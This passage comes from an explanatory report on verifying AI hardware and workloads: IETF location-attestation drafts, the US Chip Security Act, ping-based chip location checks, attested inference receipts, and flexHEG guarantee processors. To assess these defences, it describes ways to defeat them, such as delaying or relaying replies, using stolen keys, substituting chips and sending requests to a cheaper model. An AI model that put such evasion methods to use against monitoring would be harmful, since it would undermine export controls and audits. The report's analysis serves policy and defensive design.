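2. The tablet sends a nonce, and the machine returns a token signed with its attestation key.

3. The auditor or an agency checks the token and signs an endorsement that links the key to the recorded position.

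An endorsement of this kind could remain valid for months, whereas a phone's satellite reading might be valid for seconds. It also requires an auditor to visit the equipment, which V-PEA does not. But the machine the auditor sees might be a dummy that secretly passes messages to the real one elsewhere. Richardson calls this a "Sock-Puppet" attack. The auditor can have the machine flash certain lights, which makes the deception harder, but detecting it reliably requires a physical examination. The endorsement also cannot show that nobody moved the machine after the visit.

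Version 03 of this draft, dated 3 September 2026, is unfinished. It contains notes where use cases should be, and its binary format gives the hallway number and the room number the same label, 10, a mistake that was also in the March text. The draft is an individual proposal and expires on 7 March 2027.

### The May 2026 debate over dividing the work

With two drafts under discussion, the group had to consider which parts belonged in a standard. According to IETF slides from March, the geofencing proposal covered how to get the evidence and Richardson's covered how to encode the result. In May, Richardson asked the mailing list where the work should take place, and eight people contributed to the thread.

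Lopez, a co-author of V-PEA, supported a single standards-track document with a common proof about a machine's environment. He wanted the relevant expert groups, inside or outside the IETF, to write separate documents for most or all of the measurement methods. Mobile network specialists could then describe how to locate a modem, for example, and the attestation group would not have to judge their work.

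In an email of 30 May, *what/where to work o geographic/positional remote attestation*, Richardson (2026) suggested extending his own draft to serve this purpose. New sections could cover a machine's energy source, energy consumption, cooling and waste management. They would contain attestation results and endorsements, but no evidence. Verifiers and auditors would use their own methods, and each relying party would decide which ones to accept. He wrote that "the IETF isn't going to debate or endorse the evaluation mechanisms."

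This was one participant's view, not a group decision, but there are good reasons for it. The group's members are experts in protocols, and few are likely to be experts in satellite signals or data centre cooling. Location methods also change faster than standards, and a common result format would let a bank replace a weak method with a better one without rewriting the software that reads the results. The group could also probably agree on country codes much sooner than on how much to trust a phone company.

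Because of this division, the same result can rest on very different evidence. "Country: IN" might come from an auditor's visit, authenticated satellite signals or a settings file. V-PEA requires the verifier to report the level of trust it reached, but Richardson's list of geographic claims has no field for this, so another part of the result would have to carry it. Richardson expects the exact method to matter only in a few uses and in later investigations. International inspection would be one of those uses, because a government that distrusts the operator needs to know how the verifier reached its conclusion. If the IETF does not assess the methods, another body would have to, or each relying party would have to do so on its own.

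### From coordinates to the law that applies

Neither draft specifies how to map a location to a legal jurisdiction. Krishnan and colleagues identify this gap and leave it to future work. They ask who would maintain a database of boundaries, on what authority, and how the maintainer would keep it current.

The first difficulty is accuracy. If a receiver is accurate to within 50 metres and the border is 20 metres away, the machine could be on either side. A cautious verifier would accept a reading only if the distance to the border were greater than the possible error. That rule would also reject some machines that are in the right country.

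Better sensors would not settle disputed borders. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, so two verifiers using the countries' official maps could assign a server there to different countries. The country codes in Richardson's format do not define borders. Governments that wanted to rely on each other's location results would have to agree on a map, or at least on how to treat disputed areas.

Richardson points out that a machine's coordinates may not determine which law applies, even when no one disputes them. His example is South Korea's consulate in Los Angeles, which he describes as usually being in Korea for legal purposes. International lawyers would object that a consulate remains on the host country's territory, although local authorities have limited powers to enter it. That disagreement supports his point. His format lets a verifier mark a place as an exclave, a part of one jurisdiction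 that lies inside another, but someone still has to decide which places qualify.

Jurisdiction can also depend on which company controls a machine. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. Data on a server in Mumbai could therefore meet India's storage rule and still be subject to an American court order. Krishnan and colleagues point to a separate Intel design, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, that identifies who possesses the hardware. A verifier could combine it with V-PEA to check both the owner and the location, but a lawyer would still have to work out which country's rules applied.

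## The Chip Security Act: a proposed legal duty to verify where AI chips are

The IETF's location drafts are voluntary, and neither specifies how to measure the distance to a machine. The Chip Security Act, a bill proposed by members of the US Congress, would order the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, to require location checks on exported AI chips.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. According to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and China protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

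Support grew as evidence of smuggling accumulated. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening. That day the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico).

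As of 8 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but was not law. A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill that day, and the House could vote on it within the week, according to the Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The article describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, confirms that these come from the Chip Security Act. The House and Senate still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. Negotiations continued after the March vote, so the final wording may differ from the committee's.

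### What the two versions require

Cotton's text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". That could cover almost anything from a signed reply to a seal on a server. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, suggested export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and authentication software as examples.

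The committee's version is more specific. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main passages and counts about four ways to comply, any one of which is enough. One is periodic on-site audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination. Another is ping-based location verification, in which a server times a reply from the chip. The inventory clause does not specify who counts the chips, so Commerce could perhaps accept a company's own statement that they are all there.

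Supporters and critics have disagreed about who chooses the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argued that chipmakers could adopt any feasible mechanism, possibly including inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, reads the March version as leaving the choice to Commerce. The original wording is ambiguous because it requires Commerce to mandate location verification but doesn't specify who picks the method. If companies choose, they have a reason to pick the cheapest method the rules allow.

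| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reporting rule | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
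| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within two more years | Optional, within two more years |

If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, the original deadlines would require the first mechanisms by June 2027, while the committee's deadlines would require them by December 2027. Further mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2030. Rehman assumes that lobbying by the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but offers no direct evidence.

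The committee's version also sets an easier location test. A chip moved without permission from Malaysia to Thailand would be in the wrong place under the May text, but might pass a test that only checks for destinations of concern. The new reporting rule is stricter, however. An exporter that never looked for its chips might have had nothing to report under the May text, while the March text makes a missing confirmation a reason to report, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

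Neither version states how accurate a location check must be. A draft substitute from July 2025, on the House Rules Committee's website, would have required "significant confidence". The March version would require "reliable verification" to the greatest practicable extent. An engineer would need to know the permitted error, how often to repeat the check and how many failures to tolerate, which are details that usually come from a standard.

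The stated purpose of the May text is to have Commerce "issue standards", meaning the department's own requirements. The text gives no role to NIST or any outside standards body, though the Secretary of Commerce could still give the technical work to NIST, which is part of the department. Commerce would assess further mechanisms with the Secretary of Defense, and the March version adds the Secretaries of State and Energy as advisers on the first requirement.

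### How a timed reply limits the distance

In a ping-based check, the messages between a trusted server and the chip usually travel through optical fibre, where a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

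The chip is usually closer than that. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment briefly delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. All of this lengthens the round trip, so the result is an upper limit on the distance.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, but a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The trusted server is in Kuala Lumpur.

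1. At the approved site, the chip might reply in 2 milliseconds. That puts it within 200 kilometres of the server and rules out China.

2. From Shenzhen, the signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. The limit is then 2,500 kilometres or more, which includes Shenzhen.

3. The smuggler can hold the reply until 40 milliseconds have passed. The limit grows to 4,000 kilometres. This is still true, but it no longer helps to tell the two cities apart.

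4. The smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The chip has to sign a nonce that it has not seen before, so it can't start until the nonce reaches it.

An honest operator with a congested network might fail the first attempt, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. One reply in 2 milliseconds is enough, even if 99 others took 40. With several servers, the chip must lie inside every server's circle, which narrows the area.

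A smuggler could still defeat the test in some cases. Radio signals travel at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a direct radio link could reply from up to 1,500 kilometres away in 10 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use that higher speed and accept larger circles of possible locations. Subtracting signing time is also risky. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds but the smuggler signs in 1, the chip can seem 400 kilometres closer than it is. A smuggler with a stolen key could also defeat the test.

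Location is hard to verify near a border even when no one is attacking the system. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is not in China. One extra millisecond of delay on the local network could leave an honest operator unable to prove where its data centre is.

A chip that is switched off, in a crate or on a network that blocks the server does not reply, and investigators would know only that it had not replied. A successful check would not detect remote use, because a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without moving it. The defence bill addresses this separately. It would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld interviewed.

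### CSET's comparison of cost and effectiveness

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways to track AI chips. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers found shortcomings in the other methods, which included inspections by mail, inventory software, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

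They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each of the two successful methods and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

Using many scenarios makes the ranking less dependent on any single guess about costs or smuggling rates. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so they could share a mistake about how smugglers would react. Feldgoise said pings had serious limitations and that nobody could know how much smuggling the checks would deter. He expected them mainly to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

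*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Investigating the leads it produces would cost extra.

Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, initially accept any method that meets their four criteria. Some versions of the bill's inventory option would fail those criteria. A count by independent inspectors would resemble the physical inspections that CSET favours, but a count by the chips' owner would be closer to the inventory software it rejects.

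Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an operator who knew the date could prepare. For example, a company that had sold its chips to a smuggler might borrow others for the day. Counting the chips would not reveal the swap, but inspectors could detect it by having each chip sign a nonce, because the borrowed chips would have different keys.

### The dispute over feasibility

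In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

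Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, so the evidence is one side's memory of private conversations. The two statements could also both be true. NVIDIA's engineers might be able to build a location check for their own chips, while the SIA was thinking of a legal duty on many companies that have thousands of customers and several middlemen between factory and data centre.

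Existing systems support Foster's basic claim that chips can be tracked. Google already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025). NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip was in. The company would not say whether the service could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

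But Google owns the chips it tracks and has no reason to deceive itself, and Fleet Intelligence was made for customers who want to monitor their own equipment. A smuggler would try to remove the software, block its messages or steal the key. Neither system has had to work at scale against owners who resist it, so the SIA has a point when it calls the requirements untested, though that is a weaker claim than calling them infeasible.

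The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the necessary infrastructure does not exist and that chips would need extra components, more power and more processing time. A software-only ping avoids the extra components, and signing an occasional nonce takes very little computing. The infrastructure objection is stronger, because somebody has to run trusted servers close enough to the chips, and foreign governments would have to tolerate them.

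NVIDIA's public argument is mainly about trust. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should not contain backdoors or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely), because attackers could find and use them. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had questioned the company about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither the Act nor timing a reply requires a backdoor or kill switch. It adds that tracking raises the same problem for NVIDIA as backdoors do, because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy others.

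The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that ping software would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing what the chip was computing. It also says chip companies already collect more invasive data from their customers.

This answers the technical objection to pings, but NVIDIA's concern has some basis in the bill. The May text would require Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them, and ways to verify what work chips are doing. Commerce would also have to examine whether each method would create new vulnerabilities. A foreign customer might reasonably worry that such measures would follow the location check, even if the check itself were harmless.

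### Whether a deadline speeds standards or favours existing products

In July 2025, the SIA, TechNet (a lobby group for technology companies) and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" to precede any legislation, according to Transformer.

That order would reduce the risk of a bad rule, but it could also mean waiting years. CoRIM, the IETF's format for reference values, has taken more than five years so far, even though chip companies wanted it. Fewer companies have a reason to want a location check for export controls, since chip buyers gain little from proving where their chips are. Without a law, it's unclear who would pay engineers to finish the standard.

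The past 19 months offer some evidence that pressure from legislators speeds up product development. NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence seven months after the bill appeared, and announced its requirement for foreign cloud companies eight days before the defence bill's text came out. The timing does not prove that the bill was the cause, because smuggling cases had also put pressure on the company. Suppliers of other methods also saw an opportunity. GeoComply sells location checks, and in February 2026 ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* urged Congress to pass the Act.

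All of this is evidence that products are being developed faster, but it doesn't show that standards are. The EU's experience suggests that a deadline alone may not produce a standard. The European Commission asked standards bodies to finish their work for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed that date. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

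The Chip Security Act could be implemented without a standard, because both versions require Commerce to use techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording favours techniques that companies already have when the president signs the bill. For NVIDIA's chips, the obvious candidate is NVIDIA's own service, so the company would supply the evidence for a rule that applies to it. A smaller chipmaker would have to build or buy a service, and Commerce might receive reports from different services that it could not compare.

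Later reviews might not correct this. The May text requires annual assessments of new mechanisms for three years, but only to decide whether to add or replace secondary mechanisms. They do not cover the location check itself. Switching to a common method would also be expensive once thousands of data centres had installed one company's software.

There are good reasons not to write a single method into law. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* argues that no approach works best for every chip or system. It describes an alternative in which machines from the same delivery regularly contact one another to confirm that they are still together. This doesn't show where they are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. A rule requiring pings to particular servers might exclude this method even where it worked better.

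Commerce could instead standardise what every method has to achieve. For instance, a rule could set the largest permitted error, the time between checks, the format of reports and the conditions for running a trusted server. CSET's four criteria would be a starting point. One year might be enough if NIST started immediately, since its signature standard FIPS 204 took a year to go from public draft to final text. However, that draft followed seven years of preparation. The Open Compute Project could also approve a shared specification within months, but NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies sit on the committee that would vote on it.

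ISO/IEC's faster procedure would fit within the year only if someone had already written the specification. The IETF usually takes two years or more, which is too long. Commerce would therefore most likely accept several companies' methods at first, and a common standard would follow later, if at all. Much would then depend on who tested those methods. The May text requires a study of how easily people could defeat future mechanisms, but it does not require independent tests of the first ones before companies rely on them.

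## Drafts that attest AI workloads, filed by companies and individuals

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which model it runs. Four specifications from 2026 cover the AI work. Three are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post without approval. One defines a receipt for a single answer from a model, a second defines a token that describes an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act with little supervision), and a third defines a way to certify how an organisation governs its use of AI. The fourth specification, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, locks a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to approved hardware.

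### What an inference receipt contains

Attestation usually describes a machine at the time it started. Ordinary logs record individual requests but are often unsigned. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes connecting the two with a signed record of one request to a model and its response. Borys Tsyrulnikov works for Cyntrisec, whose software issues these receipts.

A receipt uses the IETF's attestation token format and typically takes up less than a kilobyte. It has 16 compulsory claims and two optional ones. These are the main ones, with values from the draft's own example where it gives them:

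| Claim | Example | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | minilm-l6-v2, 1.0.0 | No way to check; the operator chooses the text |
| Hash of the model files | 32 bytes | Compare it with a known good hash |
| Hashes of the request and response | 32 bytes each | Recalculate them from saved copies |
| Hash of the hardware's attestation document | 32 bytes | Obtain the document and hash it |
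| Measurements of the software | At least three, 48 bytes each | Compare them with the attestation document |
| Time | 21:20 UTC on 19 February 2025 | No way to check; the program reads its own clock |
| Duration and peak memory | 77 milliseconds, 0 MB | No way to check |
| Nonce | Optional | Only the party that chose it can check it |

The program that runs the model signs all these claims, but the signature shows only that the program made them. The example lists memory as 0 MB, which is presumably a placeholder, but the signature on it is still valid.

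### Tying the receipt to the hardware

Suppose a bank uses a small model on a rented server to assess loan applications, and an auditor later checks one decision.

1. The bank's program starts inside a TEE and generates a key pair there. The hardware puts the public key and the software's measurements into an attestation document and signs it.

2. An application arrives. The program runs the model and hashes the request and the response. It puts both hashes into a receipt, along with the hashes of the model files and the attestation document, and signs the receipt with its private key.

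3. The auditor checks the receipt's signature and obtains the attestation document. Its hash must match the one in the receipt, and the hardware maker's signature must be valid.

4. The auditor confirms that the document contains the key that signed the receipt, and that the measurements in both agree.

5. The auditor compares the measurements with reference values, and rejects a machine that is in debugging mode or lacks security fixes.

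Without step 4, an attacker could sign a receipt with any key and point to a genuine attestation document from another machine. In Amazon's Nitro system, the public key fits into the attestation document. Intel's report has only a 64-byte field for such data, so the program fills it with a 64-byte SHA-512 hash of the key, a nonce and some other values.

For Intel processors, the registers that identify the application are optional in the receipt, so a receipt could match a genuine machine without showing which program ran on it. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires checkers who want to confirm the program to reject receipts that omit these registers.

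A checker may also verify only the receipt and use it as a signed log entry, but Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting that result as proof that the work ran in a TEE.

### What a checker can conclude

If every check passes, the auditor knows that an approved program in a genuine TEE signed a statement linking this application to this answer. The bank can't later edit its saved copy of either without changing the hash.

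Whether the model produced the answer depends on the program. A dishonest program could send the application to a cheaper model and put the expensive model's hash in the receipt, so the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, has to examine the code behind the measurement. The hash also identifies only the model's files. If the software compresses the weights to run faster, the model's answers can change while the hash stays the same.

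The receipt is weak evidence of when the work happened. The attestation document is usually created when the program starts, and on Nitro the program gets the time from the host machine, which the operator controls. A nonce does not help an auditor who arrives a year later, because the auditor did not choose it.

The operator can also withhold receipts. Each receipt has a sequence number, but the count resets when the program restarts, and a compromised program can write any number. Tsyrulnikov suggests that an independent log could add trustworthy timestamps, though it would reveal missing receipts only if the operator had to submit every one.

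Short answers create a privacy problem. If the response is "yes" or "no", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but the auditor then needs that value to check the answer.

### What is missing when the model runs on a GPU

The draft's latest version, 02, leaves accelerator attestation out of scope. A receipt covers only the processor's TEE, even if the machine's GPU also supports confidential computing.

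This matters little for the small text model in the example, which can run on an ordinary processor. With a large model, the weights and the user's request are in the GPU's memory, and an operator who has switched off the GPU's confidential mode can copy both. The program on the processor would still hash the request, send the work to the GPU and hash the result, so the receipt would look the same as one from a protected GPU. Altered GPU firmware could also change the answer without affecting the receipt.

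Tsyrulnikov accepts this limit and forbids using a receipt as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode. The checker needs separate evidence from the GPU, and must also establish that the program was using that GPU when it produced the answer. The receipt has no field for this link. In principle, the program could refuse to start until it had verified the GPU, which would give some assurance to a checker who had read the program's code.

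Cyntrisec has so far implemented the full chain of checks only for Nitro. In a February 2026 test, the company issued a receipt on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The receipt left out the GPU, as the draft intends. But on Intel machines, Cyntrisec's software keeps the proof of the signing key in a different document from the one the receipt identifies, so under the draft's rules the receipt counts only as a signed log entry.

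A future version could pair the receipt with the token profile for devices assigned to virtual machines, which the IETF's attestation group has since adopted. That would require a new profile, because checkers must reject any receipt with a claim they do not recognise. Tsyrulnikov chose this rule to prevent attackers from adding claims that a careless checker would accept.

### Agents, organisations and model weights

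*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) specifies a token that describes an AI agent rather than a single answer. The token can include the hash of the agent's model, the dataset and region of its training data, the services it may call and how long it keeps data. Optional claims are designed for telephone networks. For instance, an agent that configures part of a 5G network could show that it runs an approved model and has permission for that type of work.

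The profile improves on AIR in one respect, because the trusted environment around the agent measures the model instead of relying on the agent's report about itself. But many of the other claims are about things no device can measure. A chip can hash a file of weights, for example, but the hash doesn't show that the training data came from Germany. Someone has to assert that, and the verifier has to decide whether to believe it.

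Messous also mistakenly assigns the number −44 to the hash function SHA-384, although in the official registry −44 means SHA-512. A verifier that followed the registry would misread the token. A second programmer would probably have noticed the mistake quickly.

Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, proposes to certify organisations instead of machines. The certificate covers eight areas, including an inventory of AI systems, access control, logging and incident response. The evidence is mostly policies, registers and monitoring data from the organisation itself. Each area receives one of three ratings, which require at least three, six or twelve months of evidence, and the lowest rating normally sets the overall level. The issuer then records a hash of the certificate on a permanent public ledger.

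The ledger can show that nobody changed the certificate afterwards, but not that the monitoring data were true. Hillier also requires that the same evidence always lead to the same result, but leaves the scoring method out of the draft, so two companies that followed the text could score the same organisation differently.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is designed for cases where a customer insists on running a valuable model on its own servers, where the company that built the model would otherwise have no technical way to enforce the contract. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware meets conditions that the builder has signed. As in the rented-server example, a key broker checks the hardware's evidence before releasing the decryption key. The builder can withdraw access later.

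OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests pass, but they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. They show that the program follows its own rules, and a builder would still have to test the actual machine. Pogorelec adds that the broker can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted its signing key.

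### Posted, discussed, adopted and deployed

| | AIR | AI agent profile | AI Governance Verified | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Borys Tsyrulnikov, Cyntrisec | Ayoub Messous, Huawei; the IETF also lists Lionel Morand and Peter Chunchi Liu | J. D. Hillier, Certisyn | OPAQUE |
| Venue | Individual Internet-Draft, addressed to the attestation group | Individual Internet-Draft, addressed to no particular group | Individual Internet-Draft, addressed to no particular group | OPAQUE's own release |
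| Versions | 00 (1 March 2026), 01 (12 March), 02 (5 July) | 00 (16 February 2026), 01 (23 February) | 02 (August 2026) | Developer preview (September 2026) |
| Intended status | Informational | Informational | Informational | Open specification |
| Implementations | Two, both by Cyntrisec | None described | None described | OPAQUE's Python software and tests |
| Recorded discussion | No slot on the attestation group's March or July agenda | No slot on either agenda | No slot on either agenda | Press coverage only |
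| Current state | Not adopted; expires 6 January 2027 | Not adopted by the attestation group; version 01 was due to expire on 27 August 2026 | Not adopted by the attestation group; expires 13 February 2027 | Preview; use by customers unconfirmed |

None of the four drafts has a documented production deployment. Cyntrisec describes its main AIR software as a demonstration. It is unconfirmed whether Messous and colleagues have replaced version 01 of their draft.

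There is little record of discussion about these drafts. In the IETF's archive of the attestation group's mailing list, neither AIR nor the drafts by Messous and Hillier appeared in any subject line between 6 and 28 July, although Tsyrulnikov had posted version 02 on 5 July. Participants may have mentioned them in other threads, or at a side meeting that month on attestation for AI agents. Tsyrulnikov refers to feedback from reviewers but does not name them.

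Other individual drafts did get meeting time. Moriarty and Smith's agenda for March included 15 minutes for a proposal for proving that a human wrote a text. In July the IETF scheduled time for both location drafts. The group had adopted them by mid-November, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, a list of the group's documents from 26 November 2026.

### What a draft lacks when it stalls

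No public record explains why the group has not adopted AIR or the agent profile. It is too early to say that AIR has stalled, because it was almost nine months old in late November, and CoRIM and the device profile each took more than a year to become group documents. The agent profile is more likely to have stalled, since its authors posted two versions within a week in February and had not posted another by June.

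Several adopted drafts had co-authors who worked for chip makers or regularly contributed to the group. The location profile had both, and an Arm engineer helped write the draft on several verifiers. AIR relies on Amazon's and Intel's attestation documents but has no co-author from either company. Having an author from a chip maker doesn't guarantee adoption, though, since Huawei designs processors and its employee's agent profile also has not been adopted.

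AIR also lacks an independent implementation. Cyntrisec wrote both the main software and a smaller Python checker, so the two programs may share misreadings of the text. The IETF does not require a second implementation at this stage, but the device profile already had working software in Veraison, the open-source verifier project, which made the profile easier for others to judge.

These drafts vary in how well they fit a group's charter. The charter of the IETF's attestation group covers evidence about "system components", including their identity, integrity and configuration. AIR fits this fairly well, though a participant could object that a record of one answer is not a statement about a component. Hillier's certificates for organisations fit badly. Other groups may also refuse such work. Mark Nottingham, a longtime chair of the IETF's HTTP group, said the group would probably not take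 on a different draft, on AI agents, because its subject was big, contentious and specific to one class of application.

The most serious gap may be the lack of a user who needs the result. The location profile had a co-author at JPMorgan Chase, a bank that might use it. Tsyrulnikov expects auditors and compliance officers to read AIR receipts but names no customer who has asked for them. Companies that sell access to AI models would have to issue the receipts, but none is among AIR's authors or implementers. OPAQUE has a better commercial argument, because model builders want to protect their weights whether or not a regulator requires it.

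### The case for publishing early

Posting a draft can be an easy way to find out whether anyone wants it. *AEP over RATS* (Sokolov, 2026), another draft on evidence about software actions, states that its purpose is to ask the attestation group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea or whether it deserves a short document.

Early publication also lets authors avoid conflicts between drafts. Tsyrulnikov compared AIR with the agent profile, confirmed that their claims use different number ranges, and suggested registering the claims together later. One section of AIR is there only to "reserve the design space" for future additions, such as the random seed used to generate an answer or a separate hash of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

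On 3 March 2026, two days after the date on the first version, Tsyrulnikov disclosed a pending US patent application that might cover AIR. In *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR related to draft-tsyrulnikov-rats-attested-inference-receipt*, he offered free licences to everyone who implements AIR, which is more than the IETF requires.

In Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, OPAQUE argues more broadly that how the industry verifies AI "should not belong to any one vendor". The article covers two related OPAQUE specifications for agents. It names one founding partner, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, but OPAQUE had not yet named the other members of its coalition.

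The drawback of early publication is that formats multiply before anyone has chosen between them. In August, the IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, listed AIR and two other receipt formats as related work. By late November, at least eight of the 35 documents that the IETF listed as related to the attestation group had titles about AI models, agents or accelerators. One was a new draft on binding evidence to the results of AI inference, a purpose close to AIR's. A company that wants to issue receipts now has to guess which format will last, and it may reasonably decide to wait.

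## Proposals from AI safety researchers and what became of them

Companies and individuals wrote the drafts on AI workloads, posted them, and waited for a group to take an interest. AI safety researchers have designed more ambitious systems, some of which would let rival governments check what each other's AI chips are doing. They have published these designs mainly as reports and papers, outside the standards bodies.

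One of the most detailed proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes how engineers could build one. A flexHEG has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from physical tampering.

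How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the parties want. If they only want to verify past work, the enclosure needs to ensure that tampering with many devices would leave traces an inspector could find. A promise about future work requires a stronger enclosure, because an operator could openly break the promise by removing the guarantee processor. The enclosure must then permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

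In the most robust version, engineers modify the accelerator's network card so that data going in and out pass through the guarantee processor, and the parties don't have to trust the accelerator's inner workings. But the guarantee processor is far too slow to repeat all the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne want it to keep up with about one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. The developer therefore declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the results to see whether they match.

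The rules can change after the chips are installed, but only if enough of the parties sign the update. If the device requires five of seven signatures, for example, no government can impose a change alone, and it takes three to block a change.

### Counting arithmetic across a cluster

A developer can evade a limit on training by describing one enormous run as several unrelated smaller ones. Petrie and Aarne use this problem as their main worked example.

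A complete record of every operation would quickly become too large. By one estimate, each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of records per second. If 100,000 accelerators contributed to one job, every device would have to store a gigabyte per second to keep a full copy of the job's records. A count of operations is much smaller, and the guarantee processors can attach it to the data the accelerators exchange.

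Take two accelerators, A and B:

1. The operator switches both off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.

2. A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. Its guarantee processor attaches a log that reads "A: 2,000".

3. B's guarantee processor copies that entry. B performs 1,000 operations on the data, so its log now reads "A: 2,000, B: 1,000".

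4. B sends its result back to A. For each entry, A's guarantee processor keeps the higher of the number it already has and the number it receives. The log at A becomes "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which adds up to 3,000.

If A had kept only a running total, it would have added the 3,000 B reported to its own 2,000 and reached 5,000, counting its own work twice. In general, if L(i) is the count a device holds for accelerator i and M(i) is the count arriving with new data, the device sets L(i) to the larger of the two. The total count for any piece of data is the sum of all the L(i).

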